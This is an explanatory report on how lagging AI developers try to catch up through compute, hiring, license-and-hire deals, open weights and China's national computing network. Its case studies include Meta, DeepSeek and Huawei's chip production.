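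xAI is not a perfect test of whether compute brings leadership, because it never had the most. Colossus may have been the largest single site, but OpenAI had more compute in total, spread over many data centers. xAI's record does show that a follower can build faster than everyone else and still lack the researchers, products and customers to make good use of what it built. In April 2026 SpaceX obtained an option to buy Cursor, a company that makes a popular AI programming tool, for $60 billion. The prospectus explains that data from Cursor's users could improve Grok.

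The chips eventually made money, largely by running a competitor's model. SpaceX's AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) lists computing leases among the reasons. At the original rate, Anthropic's rent alone would have made up about half of that revenue.

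## Meta's hiring in 2025 and the deals that move whole AI teams

In early 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, was in much the same position as xAI, with plenty of chips and money but models that were behind. It then hired researchers from the leading developers for more money than the industry had ever paid. Its new lab released its first model after nine months and came close to the leaders in independent tests after fourteen. Other companies have hired whole teams at once through deals that include a technology license.

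### How Meta rebuilt its team

Meta released Llama 4, a family of open-weight models, in April 2025. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) says the Llama models got a middling reception among users and in independent rankings. Critics also accused Meta of manipulating test results. A Meta executive denied that the company had trained its models on test questions, according to Fortune (2026). But Meta had entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4, different from the one it released, in a popular ranking based on users' votes.

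In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. As part of the deal, Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta. In *Meta’s ‘superintelligence’ effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble*, Goldman (2025) called Meta's plan for a new lab under Wang "a bold bid for relevance". The same money would have rented about 310,000 chips for a year at the price of the original SpaceX lease.

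On June 30 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced Meta Superintelligence Labs in a memo and made Wang chief AI officer. The investor Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub, took charge of products and applied research. His business partner Daniel Gross came from Safe Superintelligence, a startup that Meta had tried and failed to buy, according to The Decoder.

The memo named 11 new researchers. Seven came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from Sesame, an AI hardware company, according to eWeek's *Meta’s New Superintelligence Division*. Meta had hired more than 50 researchers and engineers by mid-August, and then paused hiring. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta was offering signing bonuses of up to $100 million (Fortune, 2025). Altman was trying to keep his own staff at the time, and one researcher who joined Meta publicly denied getting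 such a bonus. The typical offer was probably much lower.

By the end of August, at least three researchers had left the new lab, and two of them had returned to OpenAI after less than a month at Meta. In October, Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI organization. Yann LeCun, who had led its AI research for over a decade, announced in November that he was leaving to start a company. Meta's research staff therefore grew by less than the number of researchers it hired.

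### How long it took

In his memo, Zuckerberg set the goal of reaching the frontier in the "next year or so", according to VCPost's *Mark Zuckerberg Unveils 'Meta Superintelligence Labs' Led by Alexandr Wang* (2025). The lab released its first model, Muse Spark, nine months later, on April 8, 2026. Muse Spark scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests, and trailed only the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic (Artificial Analysis, *Muse Spark*, 2026). It was weaker at programming and at agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps (*Life After Llama*).

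Meta then released a new version almost every month over the summer. Artificial Analysis keeps revising its index, and its *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) gives the first Muse Spark only 43. A model's distance from the leader is therefore more informative than its score.

| Model | Months after the memo | Meta's score | Best score then | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (July 2026) | 12 | 51 | 60 | 9 |
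| Muse Spark 1.2 (August) | 13 | 54 | 61 | 7 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (September) | 14 | 61 | 66 | 5 |
| Muse Wonder (October, harder index) | 15 | 44 | 58 | 14 |

Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) reported that in August Meta tied with SpaceXAI for third place among American developers. A month later, Artificial Analysis headed its review "Meta reaches the frontier" (*Muse Spark 1.3* (2026)). That heading was generous given the five-point gap, but Zuckerberg had roughly met the goal on time.

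The index changed again in October, so the larger gap that month does not show that Meta fell back. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several tests with harder ones, mostly with private questions, which spread the models' scores out. GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, went from six points behind the leader in September to 26 behind on the new index. Muse Wonder scored 44, which still put Meta behind Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developer Moonshot (Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026)). The leaders have since improved. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62, five points more than its predecessor, but ranked only second (Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026)).

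When Meta announced Muse Wonder in October, it said it had begun its overhaul fourteen months earlier (Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026)). The Scale AI deal was sixteen months before the announcement. Meta's starting date leaves out some of the work, as xAI's did in its count of 122 days.

It is hard to know how much of this recovery came from the new researchers. Meta's lab also had far more chips than most followers, and it trained Muse Wonder in a new data center with about a gigawatt of power. A follower with the same recruits and a tenth of the chips would surely have done worse. But Meta also had many chips when it made Llama 4, so compute alone had not been enough.

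### How a license-and-hire deal works

Meta recruited most of its researchers one at a time, but a company can also hire a whole team through an acqui-hire, a deal made mainly to obtain another company's staff. In the older form, the buyer bought the company. Large technology companies now often leave the company in place, pay it for a license and hire the people they want. Critics call this a reverse acqui-hire.

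Microsoft's March 2024 deal with the chatbot developer Inflection set the pattern for later deals. Inflection's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and most of its roughly 70 employees resigned and joined Microsoft. Microsoft paid Inflection $620 million to license its models and $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring, according to the American Action Forum, a policy institute. Inflection used the money to pay off its investors, who might otherwise have sued over losing the people they had backed. It kept its models and continued as a separate company with a new chief executive.

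Buyers choose license-and-hire deals partly because they are fast. American law requires companies to report large mergers to the antitrust agencies and usually to wait 30 days, and a full investigation can take a year. License-and-hire deals often avoid that review, according to the law firm Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026). The buyer can also choose which employees it wants and leave behind the unprofitable products and most of the legal trouble.

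The license also lets the team keep using code it wrote for its old employer, which a researcher who just changes jobs has no right to do.

| Deal | Price | Who moved | What regulators did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft and Inflection (March 2024) | $650 million | Suleyman and most of about 70 staff | Britain reviewed it as a merger and cleared it |
| Amazon and Adept (June 2024) | About $330 million | Founders and about 66% of staff | The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for details |
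| Google and Character.AI (August 2024) | $2.7 billion | Two founders and about 30 others | The US Justice Department looked into it in 2025 |
| Google and Windsurf (July 2025) | About $2.4 billion | Two founders and part of the research team | Three US senators asked for an investigation |
| Nvidia and Groq (December 2025) | About $20 billion | Chief executive and most of the staff | The same senators asked for an investigation |

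The prices for Adept, Windsurf and Groq come from press reports. The Groq deal differs from the others because Groq designs AI chips, so Nvidia was licensing a rival's technology as well as hiring its engineers. Google paid about $84 million for each of the 32 people it hired from Character.AI, while Microsoft paid less than $19 million for each employee from Inflection. These averages include the license and the payments to investors, so they overstate what the employees received.

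All five deals moved people quickly. OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf, which makes a programming tool, for about $3 billion. Google announced its own deal with Windsurf the day OpenAI's exclusive right to buy it expired. No regulator has undone any of the five deals. When British officials reviewed Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff in 2024, they decided that hiring a team together with its know-how can count as a merger. But the decision took about six months, and the staff were working at Microsoft the whole time.

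American regulators have become more interested in these deals. In January 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency was beginning to examine whether companies used acqui-hires to avoid merger review, according to Reuters' *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) reports that officials have also worried that such a deal can ruin a young competitor without anyone buying it. In February Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal urged the FTC and the Justice Department to investigate the Meta, Google and Nvidia deals. If companies had to report these deals in advance, each would take at least a month longer. That delay is small for a follower that needs a year to produce a model, but a full investigation could double its mobilization time.

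### What happened to the companies left behind

Character.AI runs an app in which people chat with invented characters. Days after its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left for Google, about 100 employees at a staff retreat questioned their new interim chief executive, who had been the company's lawyer, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Founders Jump Ship for Big Tech, Leaving Colleagues Stranded* (2025). The employees became the company's owners, and it later shrank to about 70 people, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*.

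Character.AI gave up developing its own large models, adapted open-weight ones and moved to cheaper chips. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) repeats figures that 404 Media found in the chief executive's court declaration. Monthly compute spending was $13.8 million in 2024, $10 million in 2025 and about $7 million in the first eight months of 2026. Revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month, less than Character.AI spent on compute in any of these periods. Many employees left because they doubted the company would survive.

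Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Disney agreed to pay $20 million to license the company's intellectual property (CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026)), and in early December Character.AI announced that a buyer had won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. The two sums total about 2% of what Google paid in 2024.

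The founders' departure was only one cause. Character.AI had never made a profit, and several families sued it over the deaths of children who had used the app. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) reports that one mother also sued Google and the two founders. Leaving the company behind therefore did not fully protect Google.

The remaining staff at Windsurf did better. Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, agreed to buy the rest of the company within three days of Google's announcement. Inflection turned to selling software to businesses. Scale AI cut 14% of its staff a month after Meta's investment and lost work from Google and OpenAI, which did not want a company partly owned by Meta handling their training data.

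Inflection, Adept and Character.AI had all been training their own large models, but after the deals none of them was still competing to build the best ones. License-and-hire deals can therefore make one follower stronger while reducing the number of followers, which is bad for a multipolar check that depends on having several independent rivals.

### What a new employee brings

A researcher who leaves OpenAI knows which methods worked there and, just as usefully, which expensive experiments failed. The most sought-after researchers also have good judgment about which ideas to pursue, experience running huge experiments and the ability to attract other scientists, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Brief advice from such a person could save a follower months of training on the wrong approach.

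People who change employers leave behind the old employer's code, training data and chips, along with most of the colleagues who knew how to use them. Meta said it rebuilt its software "from first principles", which probably took up much of the nine months before Muse Spark. Trade-secret law discourages people from taking files with them. In a current court case about an unreleased device, OpenAI alleges that an employee sent himself more than a hundred confidential files before returning to Apple. Apple says it could not find any of them.

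License-and-hire deals have another advantage over recruiting people one at a time, because a team that moves together keeps its working habits. Meta had to combine recruits from at least four companies with its existing staff, and some people from both groups soon left.

### Whether hiring helps followers on balance

A developer that hires a rival's researcher gains labor that the rival loses, much as it would gain computing power by renting the rival's chips. But the rival keeps the knowledge that the researcher takes along. OpenAI still knew its own methods after seven of its researchers had gone to Meta. If a leader knows ten important methods and a follower knows six of them, a researcher who joins the follower may bring the other four, while one who moves to the leader brings nothing new. Frequent moves between companies therefore help followers catch up on methods.

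People who leave do take their judgment and ability to recruit with them, and leading AI companies can hire them too. In June 2026 Shazeer, who by then co-led Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI. He had been back at Google for less than two years, according to Quartz (2026). Two days later John Jumper, who won a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic.

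Small followers are the most vulnerable to losing staff. In January 2026 OpenAI hired three people from Thinking Machines Lab, including the startup's technology chief (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026)). Mira Murati, who had been OpenAI's own technology chief, founded the startup. Losing three researchers might force a startup to abandon a project, while OpenAI could lose that many without much trouble.

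According to Axios, top researchers consider pay, access to compute, the company's chance of leading the field and their trust in its management. The leader can usually offer more compute and better prospects, so a follower has to compensate with higher pay. Meta could afford this because of its advertising revenue. Hiring probably helps rich followers like Meta and Google and hurts poor ones. The leader would also become more attractive during a takeoff if researchers came to believe that only one company's work still mattered.

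### Legal limits on moving staff

California does not enforce non-compete clauses, which forbid employees to join a rival for some time after they leave. Most leading American developers are based there, so Meta's recruits could start almost at once. In Britain such clauses can be valid, and Google DeepMind has reportedly used them to keep some departing staff there from joining rivals for up to a year, on full pay. A follower that needed those particular people would wait longer under a twelve-month clause than Meta took to release its first new model.

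Visas cause less delay for researchers who are already in the country. Most foreign specialists in the United States have H-1B visas, and they can usually start at a new company once it files the paperwork. Hiring a researcher from abroad is harder, because the H-1B program admits only 85,000 new people a year and chooses them by lottery. In September 2025 President Trump also ordered employers to pay $100,000 for many new H-1B petitions, under an order that initially lasts one year. That is a small amount compared with the offers Meta was making, but a significant one for a university or a small startup. Researchers with outstanding records can apply for an O-1 visa instead, which has no annual limit.

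China restricts movement more directly. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and founders to avoid traveling to the United States, and the developer DeepSeek reportedly held some employees' passports. These measures keep knowledge in China but make it harder for Chinese companies to recruit abroad, since a researcher may hesitate to join an employer that could stop them from leaving the country.

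Such limits can appear suddenly. In October 2022 the United States barred its citizens and residents from helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips without a license, and many left their jobs within days. A government that wanted to protect its country's lead in AI could apply the same rule to researchers. A follower that plans to hire abroad in a crisis may find that the leader's government has already blocked such hiring.

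### Using AI in place of researchers

A follower would need fewer scarce researchers if AI systems could do part of their work. Suppose a project needs 100 researchers for a year. If AI does a share *s* of that work, the project needs 100 × (1 − *s*) researchers, which is 20 when *s* is 80% and five when it is 95%.

However, the last five or twenty people would be the hardest to find. As Axios pointed out, companies racing to automate AI research still place extraordinary value on the few people who know how to direct it. This makes sense if one good decision can set thousands of AI agents to work on the right problem. Automation could then make competition for those people even fiercer while making ordinary engineers much easier to replace.

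Replacing people with AI also takes chips. If replacing each of the 80 researchers required 50 copies of a model, and each copy ran on eight chips, the follower would need 80 × 50 × 8 = 32,000 chips for this project alone. The leader could run more copies of a better model, so it would gain more research labor from automation.

The follower also needs access to a capable model. Meta can use its own, but a developer without one has to pay for access to a rival's or download open weights. On the October index, the best downloadable open-weight models were 26 points behind the leader. Rivals can withdraw access at short notice. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than a week's warning.

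## DeepSeek: strong models, open weights and too few chips

A follower that has downloaded open weights cannot lose access to them the way Windsurf lost access to Claude. DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, China, publishes the weights of its main models. These include R1, which works through a problem step by step before answering. R1 came out on January 20, 2025, and performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. Within three weeks DeepSeek had so many users that it stopped taking new payments from business customers. By then Chinese companies with far more chips than DeepSeek were running R1 themselves.

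### How small DeepSeek's service was

R1 made DeepSeek's app the most downloaded free app in Apple's store, ahead of ChatGPT. Two weeks of server trouble followed (Reuters, *DeepSeek temporarily suspends API service top-ups*, 2025). On February 6, DeepSeek stopped customers from adding money to their accounts for its application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software use the model. Customers could still spend the money already in their accounts (Ning, *DeepSeek Halts API Service as Chinese Developer of Hit Chatbot Runs Out*, 2025). Payments resumed around February 25, but DeepSeek warned that server capacity would still be short during the day (The Japan Times, 2025).

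A few days later DeepSeek published figures for its service, which the cloud company Atlas Cloud reprinted. Over 24 hours on February 27 and 28, DeepSeek ran R1 and its general-purpose model V3 on an average of 226.75 servers. Each had eight H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. DeepSeek was therefore using

226.75 × 8 = 1,814 chips

on average, and 2,224 at the busiest time. If half of OpenAI's roughly 384,000 H100e at the end of 2024 ran inference, the company had about a hundred times as many chips serving users.

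The service could have been very profitable. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) puts the running cost at $87,072 a day, assuming a rent of $2 per chip per hour. Charging R1's price for every token would have brought in $562,027 a day. DeepSeek actually earned less, because the app was free, V3 was cheaper than R1 and customers got a discount at night.

The shortage was partly DeepSeek's own choice. It kept its prices far below OpenAI's while it was turning customers away. At night, when fewer people used the service, it moved servers to research and training. DeepSeek did not say how many chips it kept for research during the day. If there were many, it could have used some of them to serve more customers, at the expense of delaying its next model.

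### What publishing the weights did

Several cloud companies offered R1 before DeepSeek stopped taking payments.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| January 20 | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| February 1 | Huawei's cloud company offers R1 on Huawei's own Ascend chips |
| February 2–4 | Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance offer it on their clouds |
| February 6 | DeepSeek stops taking new API payments |
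| February 10 | A leading Chinese hospital announces the first hospital installation |
| About February 25 | DeepSeek takes payments again |
| March 4 | Beijing's city government starts using DeepSeek |

Pandaily's *Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Other Platforms Launch DeepSeek* gives the dates for Huawei and Alibaba, and Yicai Global's *Tencent, ByteDance, Other Chinese Tech Giants Embrace DeepSeek* gives the date for ByteDance. DIGITIMES reported Tencent's claim that a developer could set up R1 on its cloud in three minutes. That was possible because Tencent already had the chips, power and software.

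If owner *i* has *C*ᵢ chips and gives a share *a*ᵢ of them to a model with open weights, the total capacity behind the model is

*a*₁*C*₁ + *a*₂*C*₂ + *a*₃*C*₃ + …

DeepSeek decides only what share of its own chips runs its models. Other companies that run them can reduce their share at any time, and some have a reason to because they develop competing models. On the day DeepSeek resumed taking payments, Alibaba released a preview of its own reasoning model, QwQ-Max, and ByteDance was testing one too.

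DeepSeek also lets other companies use R1 commercially for free, so it doesn't necessarily earn anything when they run it. A customer it turned away in February could pay Tencent or Alibaba instead. Open weights made R1 widely available within days, but they did not give DeepSeek more chips for its own research or more money to buy them.

Open weights help leaders as well as followers. Microsoft and Amazon were offering DeepSeek's models by February 7, according to Tech Wire Asia (2025), and American cloud companies have far more chips than Chinese cloud companies do.

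### Announced installations

Chinese organizations quickly announced that they had installed DeepSeek. Ningbo Zhoushan Port reported using it to recognize cargo and vehicles three weeks after R1's release. The carmaker BYD added it to a driver-assistance system in some cars by mid-February. China Brief's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* cites a Chinese think tank's count of 72 provincial and city governments that had "fully deployed" DeepSeek by early March. The central government had not yet said whether it would use DeepSeek.

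The best data is on hospitals. *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts 58 installations at 48 of China's top 100 hospitals by June 2025, based on a search of the hospitals' websites and WeChat accounts. Of these, 37 installations, at 33 hospitals, dated from the month after February 10. *Medical damage liability risk of medical AI* (Wang and Zhou, 2025) gives a wider count of more than 830 hospitals by June.

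All of these counts rely on what organizations announced. Only 21 of the 58 hospital announcements mentioned testing the model before using it, and none explained how. Huanqiu's *DeepSeek在政务服务应用中的问题与对策*, a Chinese commentary on DeepSeek in government services, said that some local governments were copying each other, exaggerating their results and buying equipment they had little use for.

Many organizations bought an "all-in-one machine", a server with DeepSeek already installed. ChinAI's *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow* summarizes an investigation of this market by the Chinese outlet Leiphone. Sellers often advertised an installation as soon as they had a deal and adapted the system to the customer afterward. Testing, debugging and teaching the customer could take months. From April, inquiries fell from hundreds a day to little more than ten, and only one leading seller reported a repeat order,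 for two machines. The evidence comes mostly from salespeople, but they had reason to make business sound better than it was, so they probably didn't exaggerate the decline.

An announcement also doesn't show which model an organization is running. The full R1 has 671 billion weights, but DeepSeek also published smaller models distilled from it, based on models from Alibaba and Meta. In *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare*, Lv, Li and colleagues (2026) looked at ten hospitals outside the top 20 and found that eight ran only the distilled versions, with 32 or 70 billion weights. They estimate that hardware for the full model costs at least 2 million yuan a year (about $280,000), compared with 100,000 to 300,000 yuan for the 32-billion version. Hospitals without enough chips could install a DeepSeek model quickly, but often not the full R1.

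### Evidence of real use

DeepSeek's app had more than 190 million monthly users in China in March 2025, but it is harder to tell whether organizations used it.

In *The “DeepSeek effect” and the adoption–integration gap of generative artificial intelligence*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) surveyed critical care doctors at major Chinese hospitals before and after R1. The share using generative AI rose from 64.7% in December 2024 to 94.1% a year later. Among users, the share using it daily rose from 21% to 34%. Each survey recruited a different set of volunteers from conferences and WeChat groups, so the true increase could be smaller.

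The hospitals' own installations probably contributed little to the growth in doctors' AI use. When the survey asked the 350 doctors who used AI in 2025 why use had grown, half gave better Chinese models as the main reason and another 31% chose easier access. Only 15 named data security, which included local installation, and two named their institution's policy or infrastructure. Just over a third used DeepSeek or a related system most often, and most of the others preferred another Chinese model.

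The share of the doctors who had received any training barely changed, from 13.2% in 2024 to 13.7% in 2025. Hospitals could install R1 within weeks of its release, but almost a year later most had not taught their doctors how to check its answers.

### Why running a model well takes longer than running it

The software that runs a model differs from one kind of chip to another, even though the model's weights stay the same. It has to split the model across many chips, move data between them, reuse earlier calculations and keep each chip busy while thousands of people ask questions at once, and the best way to do each of these depends on the hardware. A simple version may work on the first day but serve far fewer people per chip than one tuned to the hardware.

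LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes how outside engineers reproduced DeepSeek's efficient system on 96 H100s. They published their results in May 2025, more than three months after R1's release, even though DeepSeek had explained much of its design in the meantime. The next generation, DeepSeek V4, required similar work again, and the research firm SemiAnalysis reports that engineers spent thousands of hours tuning software for it in roughly the six weeks after its release.

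This matters for mobilization time because a follower's chips may be ready long before its software uses them well. If the first version of the software gets a third of the possible work from each chip, 30,000 chips do the work of 10,000 fully used ones. Closing that gap would add as much capacity as buying another 60,000 chips and running them on the original software.

### DeepSeek in late 2026

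DeepSeek no longer lacks money. Li (2026) reported in *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* that the company raised its first outside funding in June 2026, more than $7 billion at a valuation above $50 billion. In October it raised nearly $16 billion more, partly from powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. At the price in the original SpaceX lease, the October money would rent about 340,000 chips for a year. But American export controls keep DeepSeek from simply buying the best chips, so it can turn money into computing power much less easily than Meta or Anthropic can.

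*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of a July AI conference in Shanghai, describes DeepSeek as partly state-owned, with no conventional business model. Investors value the company as a national champion and expect the state to support it. R1's fame therefore eventually brought in money, though more from investors than from fees paid by the companies running the model.

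The known state holdings are small. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) used company records to trace the October investors, who together hold 17.3% of DeepSeek through one partnership. The state-owned phone company China Mobile put in about 7.7% of the partnership's money, which works out as

0.077 × 0.173 ≈ 1.3% of DeepSeek.

China Telecom, also state-owned, has a stake too. The total state share could be much larger, because Graylin and colleagues wrote before the October investment and must have been referring to earlier holdings. Whatever its stake, the Chinese government has other ways to influence a company in Hangzhou.

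In early 2025, DeepSeek's R1 was close to the best models, but the company had too few chips to serve it. By late 2026, DeepSeek was behind on both models and chips. The best open-weight models from any developer were 26 points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis' October index, so DeepSeek's open models were at least that far behind.

Later Chinese models may also be less open. Graylin and colleagues cite reports from July that Beijing was considering tighter controls on exports of advanced models, although the developers they met said nobody had pressed them to stop publishing weights. New controls could not take back weights already downloaded, but a follower abroad that relies on Chinese releases could be stuck with an old model.

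### Moving to Huawei's chips

Huawei's cloud company and the startup SiliconFlow got R1 working on Ascend chips over the Lunar New Year holiday, 12 days after its release. The journalist Ben Jiang reported that Huawei said its service performed as well as DeepSeek's models running on top international chips. Some hospitals installed R1 on Ascend hardware that spring.

DeepSeek took much longer to publish its own software for these chips. On October 20, 2026, it released DeepInfer, the framework behind its commercial service, which supports Nvidia and Huawei chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). On December 1, 22 months after Huawei's first version of R1, it added the code it uses to run a newer model, V4.1 Flash, on Huawei's Ascend 950. The work itself probably took less time, since the Ascend 950 is a newer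 chip, but DeepSeek hasn't said when it began.

This software is serving real customers. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that each user received about 138 tokens a second over a two-hour period. DeepSeek's service on H800s delivered 20 to 22 tokens a second in February 2025. The models are different, though, and most of the input in the newer figures was text the system had already processed and stored.

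DeepSeek's own revenue figures suggest that Huawei's chips are still well behind. In *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, an article in the state newspaper *Global Times*, Chu (2026) reports that each Huawei Ascend card brings in $17.60 an hour at off-peak prices. In October DeepSeek had put the figure at $38 per GPU, also at off-peak prices, according to ServerNews' *DeepSeek открыла исходный код DeepInfer* (2026). If the earlier figure was for Nvidia chips running a similar model, an Ascend card does a little under half as much paid work. Similarly, developers told Graylin and colleagues that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the leading international ones.

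Training is harder to move to Chinese chips than inference. Chinese developers still train their most advanced models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they use through partners abroad. They also spend engineering time adapting models to Chinese chips, time that American developers can spend on research.

The next company to switch should need less time. DeepInfer's license lets anyone use and change it for free, so a developer using Ascend 950s can start from working code. Getting the chips may now be the slowest step.

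## China's national computing network and its domestic chips

A Chinese developer that can't get enough chips might use those in other Chinese data centers. Since 2021 the government has been trying to make this routine by linking data centers across the country, so that work can run wherever chips are available. By mid-2026 officials could monitor most of China's AI computing capacity, but nobody could direct it as a single pool. That capacity is also small by American standards, mainly because Huawei and other Chinese companies can't make enough advanced chips.

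### What Beijing is building

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main planning agency, launched the National Integrated Computing Power Network in 2021. MERICS's *China’s AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization* links it to East Data, West Computing, a plan begun in 2022 to process more data in western China, where land and electricity are cheaper. The network now has eight regional hubs, which held more than 80% of the country's AI computing capacity by March 2026, according to CGTN (2026).

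Gao Wen, who directs the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, compares the network to a power grid, which lets a plant with surplus electricity sell it elsewhere. Most demand for computing is in the east, and it varies by industry and time of day. A hospital that needs a scan analyzed in seconds should use a nearby data center, but a film studio that can wait longer for results can use cheaper chips a thousand kilometers away.

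The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) continues the project. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), the analyst Kendra Schaefer argues that export controls have pushed China to get more work from the hardware it already has, so the plan also tries to stop local officials from building unnecessary data centers and to move companies onto large public clouds. Schaefer thinks the state can do little more to speed up chip research but can organize infrastructure directly.

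Bloomberg's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (June 2026) reported that officials were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan on data centers over five years. State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of them, and Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the technology. The aim is to connect the scattered sites into one network by 2028. Government bonds and state investment funds would provide most of the money.

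Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) pointed out that officials had already projected the $295 billion in January 2025. The plan comes to about $60 billion a year, while the largest American cloud companies together planned to invest about $760 billion in 2026. This comparison understates China's strength because the plan leaves out private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, and Chinese data centers cost less to build. In September, an NDRC researcher gave a larger figure of 4 trillion yuan in direct investment by 2030, which may cover more kinds of projects.

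### Monitoring is not command

The network should eventually work like a dispatch service. Data centers would report which chips they have and how busy they are. A customer would submit a task with a deadline, a budget and a required chip type, and a dispatcher would send it to a suitable site. Wang and Wu (2026) report in *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network* that a national committee has issued nine technical documents to standardize the process.

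At the end of March 2026, China had 1.88 million PFLOPS of AI computing capacity, and the national monitoring platform covered 1.37 million of them, or about 72%. One PFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations a second. The official figures are for 16-bit arithmetic. An H100 performs about one PFLOPS at that precision, so the monitored capacity was nominally equivalent to roughly 1.4 million H100s.

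Monitored computing capacity rose to 1.45 million PFLOPS by late August, according to 第一财经's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026). 经济参考报's *全国一体化算力监测落地 算力网建设提速* (2026) put the national total at 2.185 million PFLOPS by June, up 177% from a year earlier. If both figures count capacity the same way, the monitored share had fallen to about 66%.

The national total may be too high. A 177% increase means China added about 1.4 million PFLOPS in a year, more than twice what Huawei's entire 2025 output could have supplied. The difference may be due to other Chinese chip makers and imports, or to generous counting.

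Deng Qing of Peng Cheng Laboratory calls monitoring the "eyes" of the network and a prerequisite for scheduling. If monitoring shows that 5,000 chips in Guizhou are idle, a customer can use them only if the owner agrees to a price, the customer's software works on those chips, and the data can get there. In the *People's Daily* article *超六成算力纳入监测，一体化算力网如何建？* (2026), a manager of China Mobile's scheduling platform says it is still unsettled whether there will be a single dispatcher and how participants will share the gains.

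More than 20 dispatch organizations had joined the platform by August, but it was still officially a test platform. A separate industry ministry platform connects to all 31 provincial-level platforms in mainland China and includes an online marketplace with more than 2,000 computing products. The ministry platform's next step is integrated scheduling, according to 林 (2026, *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测*). In late November, three government bodies still listed a unified national monitoring and scheduling platform as something to build (第一财经, 2026, *三部门：优化算力资源供给 构建“枢纽—区域—边缘”多层级算力设施架构*).

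Private companies' chips will be harder to include in the national network. The official interconnection plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, covers public computing resources and calls for officials to let the market lead. Bloomberg reported that it was unclear how the state network would work alongside private data centers.

China's monitoring is probably more useful than the US Army's prewar factory surveys were, because it shows current workloads. A government that already knows where the chips are could also requisition them sooner, though it would still have to decide whose work to stop.

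### How many chips Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips will provide about 880,000 H100e. Nvidia will ship 5.9 million much faster chips, worth 23 million H100e. Huawei's chips will therefore provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range.

Memory limits Huawei's output most. AI chips work best with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor so that data can move between them very quickly. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, has only begun to produce HBM in quantity. Epoch AI's breakdown for 2026 suggests how Huawei gets around the shortage:

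| Chip | Units in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that Chinese companies can make |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM from a stockpile, or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only the third row uses Chinese HBM. Before American controls on HBM took effect in December 2024, Chinese companies had bought more than 10 million stacks, enough for one or two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. A follower can use such a stockpile to increase production quickly, but only once.

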